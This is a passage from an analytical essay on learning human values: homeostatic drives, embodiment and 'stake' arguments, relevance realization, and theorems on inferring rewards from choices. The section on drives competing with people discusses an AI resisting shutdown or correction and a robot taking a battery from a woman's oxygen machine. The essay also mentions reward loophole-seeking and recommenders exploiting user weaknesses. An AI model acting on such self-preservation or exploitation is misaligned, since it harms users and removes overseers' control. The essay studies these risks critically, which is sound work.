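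One need can also reduce the value of meeting another. Suppose the animal at level 4 is also six units short of food. Its drive is then the square root of 6⁴ + 6⁴, or 50.9, and two units of water lower it to the square root of 4⁴ + 6⁴, or 39.4. The same drink is now worth 11.5 instead of 20. Keramati and Gutkin choose n > m > 1 partly to get this effect, since hunger inhibits sexual behaviour in real animals and a shortage of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus. Unlike Heylighen, they combine all the needs into one number.

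They also prove that an animal that maximizes its reward keeps its body as close as possible to the set points, provided it gives less weight to later rewards. Without that discounting, rises and falls in drive would cancel out and the total reward would depend only on where the animal started and finished, so a route that nearly killed it would score the same as a safe one between the same two states.

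Knowing the need is not quite enough to predict behaviour. In an older experiment that Keramati and Gutkin model, thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth, but showed no interest in a key that sent the same amount straight to the stomach. Keramati and Gutkin infer that the reward depends on the effect an animal expects from the taste and feel of what it swallows. They explain the appeal of saccharin, which is sweet but has no calories, the same way. An observer who modelled only the need would expect the animals to use the stomach key, and one who looked only at choices would conclude that saccharin was nourishing. Here a source model (why water matters) works properly only when combined with an error model (how the animal misjudges what it is getting).

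This does not show that values cannot be specified, because the drive formula is itself a one-line specification. The first observer mistakenly left the animal's water level out of the description of the state. An engineer using inverse reinforcement learning could include it and learn a different reward for each level. But the omission is common. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023), which applies the same theory to the craving for salt, notes that the great majority of reinforcement learning theories do not deal with the bodily origins of reward. So the example supports building a model of needs, at least where researchers know what to measure. Most of what people value, such as the old woman's remembering her husband, has no known set point, so a robot could not measure how far a person is from it.

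### Whether the machine needs something at stake

Writers on embodiment tend to conflate two theses about machines. The stake thesis is that people can rely on a machine to respect what matters to them only if the machine itself has something to lose. The modelling thesis is that the machine only needs to represent what people have to lose and act on that representation. The observer who was right about the water was not thirsty, which slightly supports the modelling thesis.

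Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, argue for the stake thesis. They start from Heidegger and translate his ideas into reinforcement learning terms. An agent is mortal if it faces terminal states, from which it cannot continue and no outside reset will restore it. In most simulations, by contrast, an agent that dies starts again. An agent's vulnerability is how much changes to its sensors, its policy or the parts it acts with make a terminal state more likely. Its empowerment is how much its actions influence future states over some period, together with how well it can predict the results. In a world without chance, the usual measure of empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states the agent can bring about. A robot that can reach any of eight rooms has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of empowerment. If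 a broken wheel confines it to two rooms, it has 1 bit, and with a dead battery it has none.

Christov-Moore and colleagues then describe how self-maintenance could lead to care. A mortal agent must keep working against its own breakdown. It cannot foresee every threat over a long period, so it benefits from keeping many options open. Other agents can widen or close off those options, so it has a reason to understand those agents and preserve their ability to act. Finally, the boundary between the agent and the world is not fixed. The agent controls even its own body imperfectly, so it may come to treat a partner who coordinates with it reliably as an extension of itself.

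Until its last step, the argument gives a robot a reason to look after only the people who are useful to it. An old woman who can neither repair the robot nor fetch it anything adds little to its options. The last step might cover her, but it depends on her reliability and ability to coordinate, and she may lose both through illness when she most needs care.

Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, tested part of this route with simulated agents. In their simplest environment one agent controls all the food, and its partner can do nothing but wait. Each has high or low energy. High energy falls to low with a probability of 0.1 at every step, and stays low until the agent gets food. At each step the agent with the food either eats or passes food to its partner, and the run ends if either of them stays low for ten steps in a row. Yoshida and Man trained this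 agent under four conditions:

- It had only its own energy to maintain.
- It could also observe its partner's energy.
- It could not observe its partner's energy, but half of its partner's drive counted towards its own.
- It could observe its partner's energy, and half of its partner's drive counted towards its own.

Under the first two conditions, the agent rarely passed food and the runs stayed short. When the partner's drive counted toward the agent's own, both agents survived for long periods. The agent that could not see its partner's state passed food very often to be safe, while the one that could see it passed food mainly when the partner was low. So an agent rarely helped if it observed its partner's need but had no term for that need in its own drive. This is a very simple case of the difference between representing a value and acting on it.

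A defender of Christov-Moore and colleagues could object that the agent had no selfish reason to keep its partner alive, because the partner had nothing to offer. Yoshida and Man also ran a version in which both agents moved around a field and either could have an accident that left it unable to move until the other fed it. They report that helping still arose only when one agent's distress counted in the other's drive. However, the chance of an accident was only 1 in 2,000 per step, so an agent gained little from keeping its partner alive for future help. Agents might learn to help for selfish reasons if accidents were more common.

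Christov-Moore and colleagues cite the experiment as support, because caring appeared when the self expanded to include another. But Yoshida and Man made that expansion themselves by writing the partner's drive into the formula with a weight of one half, which is a way of specifying a value. They also did not test an agent that had no needs of its own and had the partner's drive as its only goal. Such an agent would presumably pass food whenever its partner was low. Without that comparison, the experiment cannot show that having something at stake contributes to care.

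In a further experiment, the agents learned to read each other's needs from outward expressions. Each agent trained on its own expressions, whose causes it knew, and applied what it learned to its partner. The method relies on all the agents expressing internal states in exactly the same way. A robot with a low battery does not turn pale or snap at people, so it could not learn to recognise an old woman's hunger by studying itself and would need evidence from people.

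Much of the stake thesis therefore remains untested. Christov-Moore and colleagues leave to future work their central claim, that pursuing empowerment over long periods leads to care for others. They also leave open how agents with different kinds of body interact and how agents that seek empowerment behave when they compete.

### A drive that competes with people

A machine that seeks to preserve itself may also seek things that people need. Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that it might resist being switched off or corrected. They reply that a powerful agent with no stake in the world could be more dangerous, and that a vulnerable one might accept correction because it shares people's priorities. They also expect a mortal agent to be wary of anything it cannot undo. A robot this cautious might well spare the chipped cup without knowing what it meant. But it would have the same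 reason to spare a drawer of dead batteries and to resist its own destruction, which is the least reversible thing that could happen to it.

Heylighen attributes selfishness, pecking orders and the human pursuit of power to organisms' evolution in competition for resources. His account gives grounds for concern about artificial agents that maintain themselves. A designer could build such an agent without putting it through that history, but a shortage of resources would still set its needs against people's.

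By Yoshida and Man's figures, an agent's drive is 0.05 when its energy is high and 3.00 when it is low. If both agents have low energy, the one with the food reduces its drive by 2.94 if it eats but by only 1.47 if it feeds its partner, so it eats first. Suppose the power fails in the old woman's house and one backup battery remains, which can run either the robot or her oxygen machine. A robot built on this formula would take the battery. To make it put her first, the designer would have to give her need a weight above 1 and then decide which of her needs deserve that weight. The designer would then be specifying values again, while also having to deal with the robot's competing drive.

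### Values borrowed from people who have bodies

Although Heylighen grounds values in self-maintenance, he supports the modelling thesis. A language model does not produce its own parts or secure its own electricity. He says it has "acquired preferences" but no "inherent values", and that it picks up the values implicit in human writing along with the knowledge. A model trained to predict text learns how people continue a sentence such as "Killing innocent people is", and hardly anyone continues it with approval.

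Heylighen thinks that models learn what is relevant in the same way. If an answer has 500 words and each could be any of 10,000, there are 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible answers, far too many for any computer to compare. A language model instead picks a few likely words at a time, using what people have found worth writing in similar contexts. For this reason Heylighen dismisses a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a superintelligent machine told to make paperclips turns everything, including people, into paperclips. He argues that a language model asked to plan a paperclip factory would not propose human flesh as a raw material, because nothing in its training text would make that a plausible next step.

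This fits a system that only continues text, but it fits less well once developers also train the system to reach goals. They then reward it for results, and a plan can get results without being one that people would have written. Heylighen himself warns that a system under strong pressure to maximise one measure will look for loopholes in it.

Heylighen's claim that language models have absorbed human values but have no desire for power or survival also faces a difficulty. People write about ambition, revenge and the fear of death at least as often as about kindness, so if models pick up values from text, they could pick up these as well. Heylighen can reply that a model reproduces such desires only when the context calls for them. But the same would then be true of its good values, and he does say that acquired preferences lack the persistence and force of biological ones. He also reports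 that overly agreeable chatbots have encouraged delusions in users, some of whom killed themselves. So the absence of a selfish drive removes one danger, but it doesn't give a model a stable concern for the person it is talking to.

Heylighen doubts that the stake thesis could be put into practice soon, arguing that a robot's hard, inert body is not precarious in the way a metabolism is. Jaeger and colleagues likewise hold that designers can make a machine imitate motivation, but that only something whose existence is really precarious can have it. If they are right, an energy counter in a simulation gives an agent nothing to lose, and Christov-Moore and colleagues would have to build something much closer to an organism.

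### Whether relevance can be computed

Jaeger and colleagues challenge the modelling thesis more directly. They build on a 2012 theory of relevance realization by the cognitive scientist John Vervaeke and colleagues. Relevance realization is the process by which an agent picks out the few features that matter to what it is doing, from a world with no definite number of them, and so turns a vague predicament into a problem it can work on. Vervaeke and colleagues described it as a continual trade-off between opposed strategies, such as exploring and exploiting, or focusing and spreading attention. Jaeger and colleagues, who include Vervaeke, extend the idea to all organisms and argue that no algorithm can fully capture it.

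Jaeger and colleagues argue that an algorithm works in a small world, where someone has already defined the possible states and operations, while organisms live in a large world and have to define their own problems. Nobody can list in advance everything that might be relevant, and relevant things have no property in common, just as no single trait makes an animal fit in every environment. Rules of thumb do not help, because choosing the right one leads back into the regress that Dreyfus described. Jaeger and colleagues also argue from autopoiesis, in which the processes in a cell produce one another, so none of them can exist first. They follow the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen in holding that an algorithmic model of such a system must be incomplete.

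Jaeger and colleagues grant that algorithms can imitate relevance realization and approximate parts of it. This matters for machines because organisms do not realize relevance perfectly either. They write that an organism's choices need only be good enough. If an animal can manage with evolved habits that sometimes fail, the argument does not show that a machine with trained habits must do worse. A designer would still have reason to worry if the part an algorithm misses were small but vital, as Yudkowsky believes of human values, but Jaeger and colleagues do not show that it is.

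In September 2026 a group at the University of Washington turned the theory into an algorithm. Theologitis, Light and colleagues (2026), in *Realize What Matters*, wanted language models to answer questions whose evidence lies scattered across more documents than a model can read at once. They took from Vervaeke and from Jaeger and colleagues the idea that relevance depends on the task and changes as an agent learns more. Their method, R3CON, works in three stages:

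1. A language model notes what each document contributes to the question. It then goes through every document again with the notes on all the others in front of it, because a detail may become relevant only in the light of something found elsewhere.
2. The model designs a structure for the information, such as a table or a hierarchy, and fills it in from the original documents.
3. A program-writing agent uses the notes and the structure to work out the answer.

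Theologitis and colleagues illustrate the first stage with Bram Stoker's *Dracula*, a novel made up of letters, diaries and newspaper cuttings. They asked how many people Dracula killed on his voyage to England and during his stay there. A newspaper reports an unidentified body lashed to a ship's helm, and the captain's log ends with his plan to tie his hands to the wheel. On the second pass, the model connects the two and counts the captain as a victim. R3CON found all 13 victims, while all nine rival methods failed to account for the deaths aboard the ship.

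The larger tests used CorpusQA and Loong, two collections of questions on business, legal and scientific documents. With the same language model, R3CON answered 70.6% of the CorpusQA questions correctly, against 50.8% for the best rival, and 37.4% of the Loong questions, against 29.0%. Another language model marked the answers. Without the first stage, R3CON's scores fell to 52.6% and 24.0%, so the repeated search for relevant material accounted for much of its lead. On CorpusQA it also matched Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which scored 70% with the larger Claude Sonnet 5 model at 3.7 times the cost. On Loong's legal questions, R3CON was level with its nearest rival.

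These results are evidence that a machine can revise its view of what is relevant. They do not refute Jaeger and colleagues, who allow for imitation and would point out that people supplied the question and a fixed set of documents. R3CON also relies on a language model trained on human writing to judge what matters to the question. It organises that judgement rather than producing it from nothing, much as Heylighen would expect.

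The tests also used questions with definite answers, and none was about what mattered to a person. Suppose the kitchen robot had the old woman's letters, her photographs and a list of everything in the house. If it were asked which objects she would grieve to lose, a robot using a method like R3CON might connect a cup in a honeymoon photograph with the chipped one in the cupboard. But she told it to tidy up, so it would have to think of that question itself. Researchers could test for this by giving a system the same records and an ordinary chore, then counting how often it asks before throwing away something irreplaceable.

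## What can be proved about inferring values from choices

The robot that watched an old woman's breakfasts never learned whether she valued her chipped cup, because two reward functions predicted the same choices. Computer scientists and economists have proved how general this problem is. Their theorems assume an observer with unlimited data and computing power, so more data or faster machines will not solve it. A designer can still question the theorems' assumptions and how far results about arbitrary agents apply to people.

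### Many reward functions behind one behaviour

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) set out to describe every reward function under which an observed policy is optimal. Usually many reward functions qualify, and the least informative gives every action in every state the same reward. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, all policies are optimal when the reward is zero everywhere, so this function fits whatever the person does. Ng and Russell preferred reward functions under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by a wide margin. This rules out the constant function, but the observed behaviour doesn't justify the preference.

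Some of the remaining ambiguity does no harm. Doubling every reward changes no decision. Nor does potential shaping, a change that pays the agent a bonus for entering a state and takes it back when the agent leaves:

new reward = old reward + γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Here Φ assigns each state a number, and γ, the discount factor, is the fraction of its value that a reward keeps for each step of delay. Suppose the old woman can walk through a park, γ is 0.9, and Φ is 100 for the park and 0 elsewhere. She gains 90 on entering and loses 100 on leaving one step later. The loss is 90 when discounted to the moment she enters, so the two cancel and she has no more reason to visit the park than before.

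The ambiguity about the chipped cup matters, but an observer might resolve it by seeing whether she accepts an offer to buy the cup. Researchers have shown that watching an optimal agent in enough different environments removes this kind of doubt, but only if the observer knows that the agent is optimal.

### Four explanations of one chocolate habit

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped the assumption that the person is rational. They treated behaviour as the result of a hidden reward function R and a hidden planner p. The planner is the procedure, rational or not, that turns R into a policy π, so that p(R) = π. The observer sees only π, and any pair (p, R) that produces π is compatible with everything the person does.

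The first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy. The proof is that a planner can ignore the reward function and always output that policy. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

Suppose a man eats a bar of chocolate every evening. At least four accounts of him fit.

| Account | Value of eating | Value of abstaining | How he chooses | What a helpful robot would do |
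|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Takes the better option | Buy more chocolate |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Takes the worse option | Throw the chocolate away |
| Habit | 0 | 0 | Eats, whatever the values | Nothing in particular |
| Weak-willed | −1 | 0 | Counts later harm at a quarter of its size | Help him to stop |

Armstrong and Mindermann show how to build the first three accounts for any policy. The rational account gives a reward of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else. The anti-rational account reverses both the rewards and the planner, and the habit account assigns the person no aims. A friend might give the weak-willed account, in which the chocolate brings pleasure worth 1 tonight and damage worth 2 later. The man counts the damage as only 0.5, so eating looks to him like a gain of 0.5 when it is a loss of 1.

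Testing the man further would reveal nothing new, because Armstrong and Mindermann already allow the observer to know what he would do in every situation. If he would refuse fruit and eat chocolate, then he values chocolate above fruit on the rational account, values it below fruit on the anti-rational account, and has another habit on the habit account. He might also say that he wishes he could stop, but speaking is an action too, and the rational account can treat the remark as something he gets a reward for saying.

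### Why the simplest explanation is no better

Scientists who have too many explanations usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs them both, which is called their Kolmogorov complexity. Their argument has two steps:

1. Anyone who has a compatible pair can obtain the policy with one short instruction, which applies the planner to the reward function. So no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy.
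2. Anyone who has the policy can build the rational, anti-rational and habit accounts with a few short instructions. So these three accounts are hardly more complex than the policy.

Suppose the shortest program for the man's whole policy takes a million bits, and the extra instructions in each step come to 100 bits. Then every compatible pair takes at least 999,900 bits, and the three accounts take at most 1,000,100 each. Even if the weak-willed account is the true one, it can be at most 200 bits shorter than any of them.

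Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that the true account is much longer. A complete account would have to state how far each of a person's choices falls short, which takes a great deal of numerical detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods. A full account would have to give the size of this effect and explain why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which behaviour is irrational. Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour, and some participants in a study of gambles changed their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument. An observer who settles on one account therefore adds something from their own culture and history that was not in the man's behaviour.

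A second result holds even if the true account is short. Reversing both the reward function and the planner in the true account leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds only a few bits to the program, so a preference for simplicity cannot distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite. The proof assumes a reasonable programming language. Someone could design a language that expresses the true account in a single symbol, but they would need to know the true account first.

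Other measures of simplicity do not help much. Armstrong and Mindermann consider counting the program's running time as well as its length, but find ways to write the three accounts that keep both low. Limiting only the reward function's complexity still allows the habit account, whose reward function is as simple as possible, and limiting only the planner's complexity allows the other two. Requiring both parts to be about equally complex, as some people have suggested, excludes all three accounts but allows mixtures of them, such as one in which a man acts from habit on weekdays and rationally at weekends.

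Armstrong and Mindermann also consider how bad a mistake could be. They measure this by regret, the gap between the best result a machine could have achieved, by the person's true reward function, and the result it did achieve. Adapting an earlier theorem, they show that whatever the machine does, there is some reward function by which its regret is at least half the largest possible regret. Suppose a robot must either buy chocolate for the man or throw his supply away, and the right choice scores 1 and the wrong one −1. The largest possible regret is 2, which a robot that always buys chocolate will reach if that choice is wrong. A robot that tosses a coin averages 0, so its regret is 1 whichever choice was right, and no strategy can guarantee less. This is a worst case, and a robot that assumed most people know roughly what is good for them might usually do far better, but it could not have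 got that assumption from their behaviour alone.

### Assumptions that observation cannot supply

Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to the philosopher David Hume's claim that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise. For Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, the result means that P(behaviour | R) has no value until someone assigns a probability to each planner. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the machine needs "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about which reward functions are likely or what counts as approximately rational behaviour. The exponential formula is one such assumption.

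Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, give examples of these assumptions. Some are part of how people ordinarily understand each other, for instance that a person who is red in the face and shouting insults at you is probably angry, and that this is bad. Others resolve conflicts within a person, such as the assumption that moral values matter more than tastes. A third kind covers how to extend someone's preferences to situations they never expected. Gorman and Armstrong think a complete list would be too complex to write by hand, so they expect developers to try some assumptions, see what the machine does and revise them. Programmers may also add assumptions without noticing, when they correct an "obvious" error or label data in a way that includes a value judgement.

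They also warn that a machine could misuse what it learns about people's mistakes. In their simulation, a recommender system chose one of 1,000 videos a day for each user, and users were more likely to finish a video if it suited their preferences or exploited their weaknesses, for example with cliffhangers. A system that knew users' preferences and weaknesses got them to finish 77% of its videos but left them worse off than if they had done something else. A system that always chose the video each user would most prefer got them to finish only 46% but left them better off. Gorman and Armstrong conclude that machines should learn values directly instead of inferring them from knowledge of human biases. Their result depends partly on the simulation's assumption that exploiting a weakness never benefits the user. It does show that an accurate error model, which a designer might want in order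 to help the chocolate eater, would be equally useful to someone selling him chocolate.

### When a person has not noticed an option

Unlike the weak-willed man, who knows his options and chooses badly, a person may choose well among the options she has noticed but miss a better one. *Revealed Attention* (Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay, 2012) studies what economists can infer about preferences in this case. If they assume nothing about attention, they can infer nothing about her preferences, because she may have noticed only the option she chose. This resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem, with attention in place of the planner.

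Masatlioglu and colleagues therefore add one assumption. They call the set of options that a person notices her consideration set, and they assume that she picks the best option in it. Her attention is an attention filter if removing an option she had not noticed leaves her consideration set unchanged. In symbols, where S is the set of available options and Γ(S) is the set she notices,

if x is not in Γ(S), then Γ(S without x) = Γ(S)

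The assumption holds for someone who doesn't know she is overlooking anything, because she cannot react when something she never saw disappears. It also holds for a shopper who looks only at the three cheapest suppliers.

Suppose a café offers scones (x), teacakes (y) and shortbread (z) on Monday, and the old woman chooses a scone. On Tuesday the teacakes have run out, and she chooses shortbread, though scones are still available. If her tastes stayed the same, her attention must have changed when the teacakes disappeared, because otherwise she would have chosen a scone again. Under the attention filter, removing an item she had overlooked would not change what she notices, so she must have noticed the teacakes on Monday. She still chose a scone, so she prefers scones to teacakes.

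How she ranks scones against shortbread remains open, since her choices fit either of these accounts:

| Her true ranking | What she noticed on Monday | What she noticed on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Shortbread, scone, teacake | Scones and teacakes | Scones and shortbread |
| Scone, teacake, shortbread | All three | Only shortbread |

The same two choices settle a different comparison under a rival theory of attention, which Masatlioglu and colleagues mention. It assumes that a shopper who notices a product on a crowded shelf will also notice it on an emptier one. The old woman chose a scone on Monday, so she must have noticed the scones. Under this theory she also noticed them on Tuesday, when she chose shortbread, so she prefers shortbread to scones. But the theory does not establish whether she noticed the teacakes on Monday, so it leaves open how she ranks them against scones.

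Some economists hope to avoid such theories by judging welfare from choices alone. They would call y better than x if people sometimes choose y when x is available but never choose x when y is available. Masatlioglu and colleagues describe a supermarket where this rule gives the wrong answer. A customer likes t best, then x, then z, then y, but visits only the first aisle, which holds two products. The shop puts y and z there whenever it has them. It can't fit x and y in the same aisle, and it puts t in the first aisle only if there is space left.

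| In stock | In the first aisle | Customer takes |
|---|---|---|
| x, y, z, t | y, z | z |
| x, z, t | z, x | x |
| x, t | x, t | t |
| x, y | y | y |

She never takes x when y is in stock, so by the rule y is better for her. The attention filter gives the right answer, which is that she prefers x to y. Removing y changed her choice from z to x, so she prefers z to y, and removing z changed it from x to t, so she prefers x to z. The economists who judged by choices alone had in effect assumed that she looked in both aisles.

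The attention filter assumption can also be tested, because some patterns of choice would contradict it. But it yields information about preferences only when removing an unchosen option changes a person's choice. Perfectly consistent choices fit a person who notices every option and has a stable ranking, but they also fit a person who notices only what she takes. The old woman's choice of the sound mug at breakfast never varies, so a robot would learn less from it than from her two visits to the café.

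### How wrong the assumed model may be

A model is misspecified if its assumptions are false of the people it describes. Every model of human choice is misspecified to some degree, so designers need to know how much error they can tolerate. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) suppose that a machine uses one model of choice to infer a person's reward function from unlimited data, while the person's choices follow another model. They then ask whether the inferred reward function must be equivalent to the true one, by either of two standards. The easier standard requires that the same policies be best under both reward functions, and the stricter one that both rank all policies in the same order.

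| Model the machine assumes | Errors it tolerates if only the best policies must match | Errors it tolerates if the whole ranking must match |
|---|---|---|
| The person always acts optimally | None | None, and it can fail even when the model is true |
| The exponential formula (Boltzmann rationality) | Any, so long as the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best actions most often | Only a wrong value of β |

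Assuming the wrong β in the exponential formula only rescales the inferred rewards, without changing their order. If someone chooses the mug over the cup 73% of the time, a machine that assumes β = 1 infers a gap of 1 between them, and one that assumes β = 2 infers a gap of 0.5, but both rank the mug higher. With limited data, a wrong β can still do damage. The formula fails by either standard for the weak-willed chocolate eater, because he usually takes the worse option and the machine would conclude that it was the better one.

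Skalse and Abate also showed that none of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor, or to wrong beliefs about what each action leads to. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that the inferred reward function may not be similar to the true one even when an error of this sort is small, contrary to what they had presumed two years earlier. They measure the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0, where two functions rank all policies identically, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. Under every standard model, the inferred reward function can be at least 0.5 from the true one, however small the error in the discount factor.

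In the park example, a robot that assumes a discount factor of 0.9 cannot tell whether the old woman gains 90 on entering the park and loses 100 on leaving, because it calculates that the two cancel. If her discount factor is really 0.89, the loss is worth only 89 on entry, so each visit gains her 1. If both amounts were a thousand times larger, each visit would gain her 1,000. The robot therefore cannot distinguish a reward function under which the park is nothing special from one under which she would give up almost anything to walk there.

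Errors about consequences work in the same way. Suppose the robot believes that the old woman's toaster burns half of her toast. A reward of 1,000 for good toast and −1,000 for burnt toast then averages 0. So does a reward of 0 for both, and so does a reward of −1,000 for good toast and 1,000 for burnt toast. If the toaster really burns only 49%, the first function averages 20 and the third averages −20. The same ambiguity causes trouble when the robot's beliefs are correct but the world changes. If her family buys a toaster that never burns anything, the average rises to 1,000 under the first function, stays at 0 under the second, and falls to −1,000 under the third.

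Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for small errors in the observed behaviour. By the exponential formula with β = 1, a person who values tea 0.001 more than coffee chooses tea 50.025% of the time, and a person with the opposite preference chooses it 49.975% of the time. A tiny error in measuring these percentages could therefore reverse the inferred preference. But someone so nearly indifferent loses almost nothing if the robot makes the wrong drink. The park and toaster examples are more serious because the hidden rewards there can be arbitrarily large.

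These results concern guarantees, so they show that some reward functions would lead the machine badly astray, but not that human reward functions are among them. Skalse and Abate suggest that designers might avoid some of this by restricting the reward functions the machine considers, for example by excluding enormous bonuses that cancel out. The designers would then have to be sure that they had not excluded the true reward function, so the restriction is another assumption about what people want. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, do not expect anyone to remove all error from a model of choice, except perhaps in narrow domains, because a complete model would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science. Researchers have measured the harm that particular errors do in practice, and those experiments are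 a better guide to ordinary cases than worst-case theorems.

The choice of model can also determine whether unlimited data would identify the reward function. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, studied this in systems that learn from people's comparisons of short clips of behaviour. Researchers usually assume that people prefer the clip with the larger total reward. Suppose a robot receives a reward of −1 for every minute until it has made the tea. In one two-minute clip it walks towards the kettle, and in another it wanders off. Both clips total −2, so the usual model predicts that people will choose between them at random. The model predicts the same if the reward is +1 a minute, but a robot trained on that reward would collect more of it by never making the tea.

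Knox and colleagues propose that people judge how far each clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. They prove that if people judge this way, unlimited comparisons identify a reward function with the same best policies as the true one. The usual assumption does not guarantee this, for instance when a task can take different lengths of time. Their proposal replaces that assumption about people with another, that they can recognise good behaviour when they see it.

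### How far the proofs reach

The theorems rule out learning values from choices without assumptions about the person, but they don't show that those assumptions must be elaborate. If someone chose exactly by the exponential formula, and the machine knew her discount factor and the consequences of her actions, it could learn from unlimited data how she ranks every policy, even though the formula doesn't explain why she wants what she wants. Likewise, the attention filter makes it possible to infer that the old woman prefers scones to teacakes without any account of what she likes about scones. So an error model or an attention model can be enough in principle, and Armstrong and Mindermann did not prove that a machine needs a source model.

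But people do not choose by the exponential formula, and correcting the formula may require more than a list of common mistakes. To call the chocolate eater weak-willed, an observer has to believe that his health matters more to him than his evening pleasure. A source model could supply this belief, for example from knowledge of what illness is like and how people feel about having brought it on themselves. A doctor's advice or a survey of people who had given up chocolate might also supply it, if the designer had reason to trust these sources on what is good for the man. The theorems show only that the information has to come from outside the man's behaviour, so they give no reason to prefer any one of these sources.

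These results also cover only behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob, with a strong hand, deciding whether to call or fold. If she wants money and judges by the cards, she expects to win, so she calls. If she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win, and his confident play convinces her that his hand is stronger, she also calls. The same call therefore fits two aims that are exact opposites in this game. Someone who could read the procedure in her head might see which aim she was following, but would first have to know what its symbols stood for. Some researchers hope that feelings could provide this kind of internal evidence.

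One objection to this argument is that people work out what others want every day and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that their theorem applies to people too, so people must share assumptions, beyond a preference for simplicity, that they did not learn from observation. This is encouraging for designers, since it means that a workable set of assumptions exists and that a human mind can hold it. But agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, since two friends may agree that the chocolate eater is weak-willed because they share a prejudice against chocolate. The differences between Americans and Indians also suggest that people do not all share the same assumptions, so a designer would have to decide whose to use.

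People may get some of these assumptions from their own experience. A woman who has eaten chocolate against her better judgement readily suspects that a man who hides his chocolate wrappers has done the same. Yoshida and Man's simulated agents infer each other's needs in this way, but a machine has no human experience to draw on. It can find the assumptions in novels, letters and advice columns, where people explain one another's motives, but writing is also behaviour, so interpreting it takes assumptions too. The machine would have to assume that the writers mostly understood the people they wrote about and mostly meant what they said. That is a far weaker assumption than a theory of motivation, but it may be enough.

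## Experiments on modelling the person who chooses

To measure how much harm a wrong model of a person does, an experimenter has to know what the person wants and compare it with what the machine inferred. Asking people is not enough, because interpreting their answers requires assumptions about which biases affected them. Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan made this point in *Human irrationality* (2021), and instead simulated people whose reward functions they had chosen. Other researchers have mostly done the same.

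### People who plan badly

A rational agent can work out how good a state is with a rule called the Bellman equation:

value of a state = the highest average, over all actions, of (reward now + γ × value of the next state)

Here γ is the discount factor, as before. Chan and colleagues created eight kinds of irrational person by changing one part of this rule at a time.

| Part of the rule | Kinds of person who result from altering it |
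|---|---|
| Picking the best action | One who errs at random, by the exponential formula |
| The chances of each outcome | One who overestimates their control over events; one who is too optimistic or pessimistic |
| The reward | One who is averse to losses |
| Adding present and future rewards | One who cares only about the most intense moment |
| The discount factor | Three kinds of short-sighted person |

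They placed these people in 20 small random worlds, each with ten states and two actions. The learner knew that the reward function was one of 64 candidates, watched the person for up to 30 steps, and used Bayes' rule to give each candidate a probability. It was scored by log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward function, so lower is better. Before seeing anything, a learner that treats all 64 as equally likely scores 4.2. A learner so sure of a wrong candidate that it gives the true one a probability of 0.001 scores 6.9, which is worse than if it had ignored the person.

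When the learner assumed the exponential formula with β = 10 but the person was irrational in some other way, its inferences were far worse than those of a learner with the right model. In one example, a woman who looks only four steps ahead is on a grid of ice with holes in it. She heads for the reward at the bottom because the one at the top is more than four steps away. A learner that assumes she can see both concludes that the bottom reward can't be much smaller than the top one.

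The learner often did much better when it assumed the right type of irrationality and got only the degree wrong. It even coped with assuming the wrong variety of short-sightedness, for example when it modelled a person who ignored everything beyond a fixed number of steps as someone who discounted the future too steeply. A designer who knows that people are short-sighted may therefore not need to measure exactly how short-sighted they are.

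The comparison is somewhat unfair to the exponential formula. With β = 10, the formula predicts that someone choosing between two options will take one that is worse by one unit only about once in 22,000 times, so a single lapse drastically changes what the learner infers. With β = 1, the predicted rate is 27%. The 2022 work on modelling people's rationality level found that the same formula can accommodate many biases when β is estimated from data. Some of the loss that Chan and colleagues measured may therefore come from the high β rather than from assuming the wrong type of person.

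They also found, to their surprise, that a person's mistakes can help the learner. In a simulation, a driver had to merge into traffic. The learner knew how many steps ahead she planned and had to work out which of four reward functions she had.

| Steps the driver looks ahead | Information gained, out of a possible 1.386 | Similarity of inferred and true reward (1 = same direction), by a second method |
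|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.696 | 0.999 |
| 5 | 0.562 | 0.940 |
| 7 | 0.004 | 0.350 |

The driver who looked seven steps ahead merged between the other two cars under all four reward functions, so her driving revealed almost nothing about which one she had. The more short-sighted drivers did the same unless they valued speed highly, in which case they swerved off the road to overtake. Random errors can also be informative. A perfect chooser always takes the better drink, whether it is better by one unit or by four. Someone who follows the exponential formula with β = 1 takes it 73% of the time in the first case and 98% in the second, so the frequency of her errors shows how strongly she prefers it.

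The learner needs a precise model of people's errors to benefit from them in this way, and in these experiments the researchers supplied it. Chan and colleagues note that the benefit was very limited when Rohin Shah and colleagues (2019) had a neural network learn people's biases for itself. Shah and colleagues attributed this to the brittleness of their network, but Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility theorem is also a reason to expect trouble.

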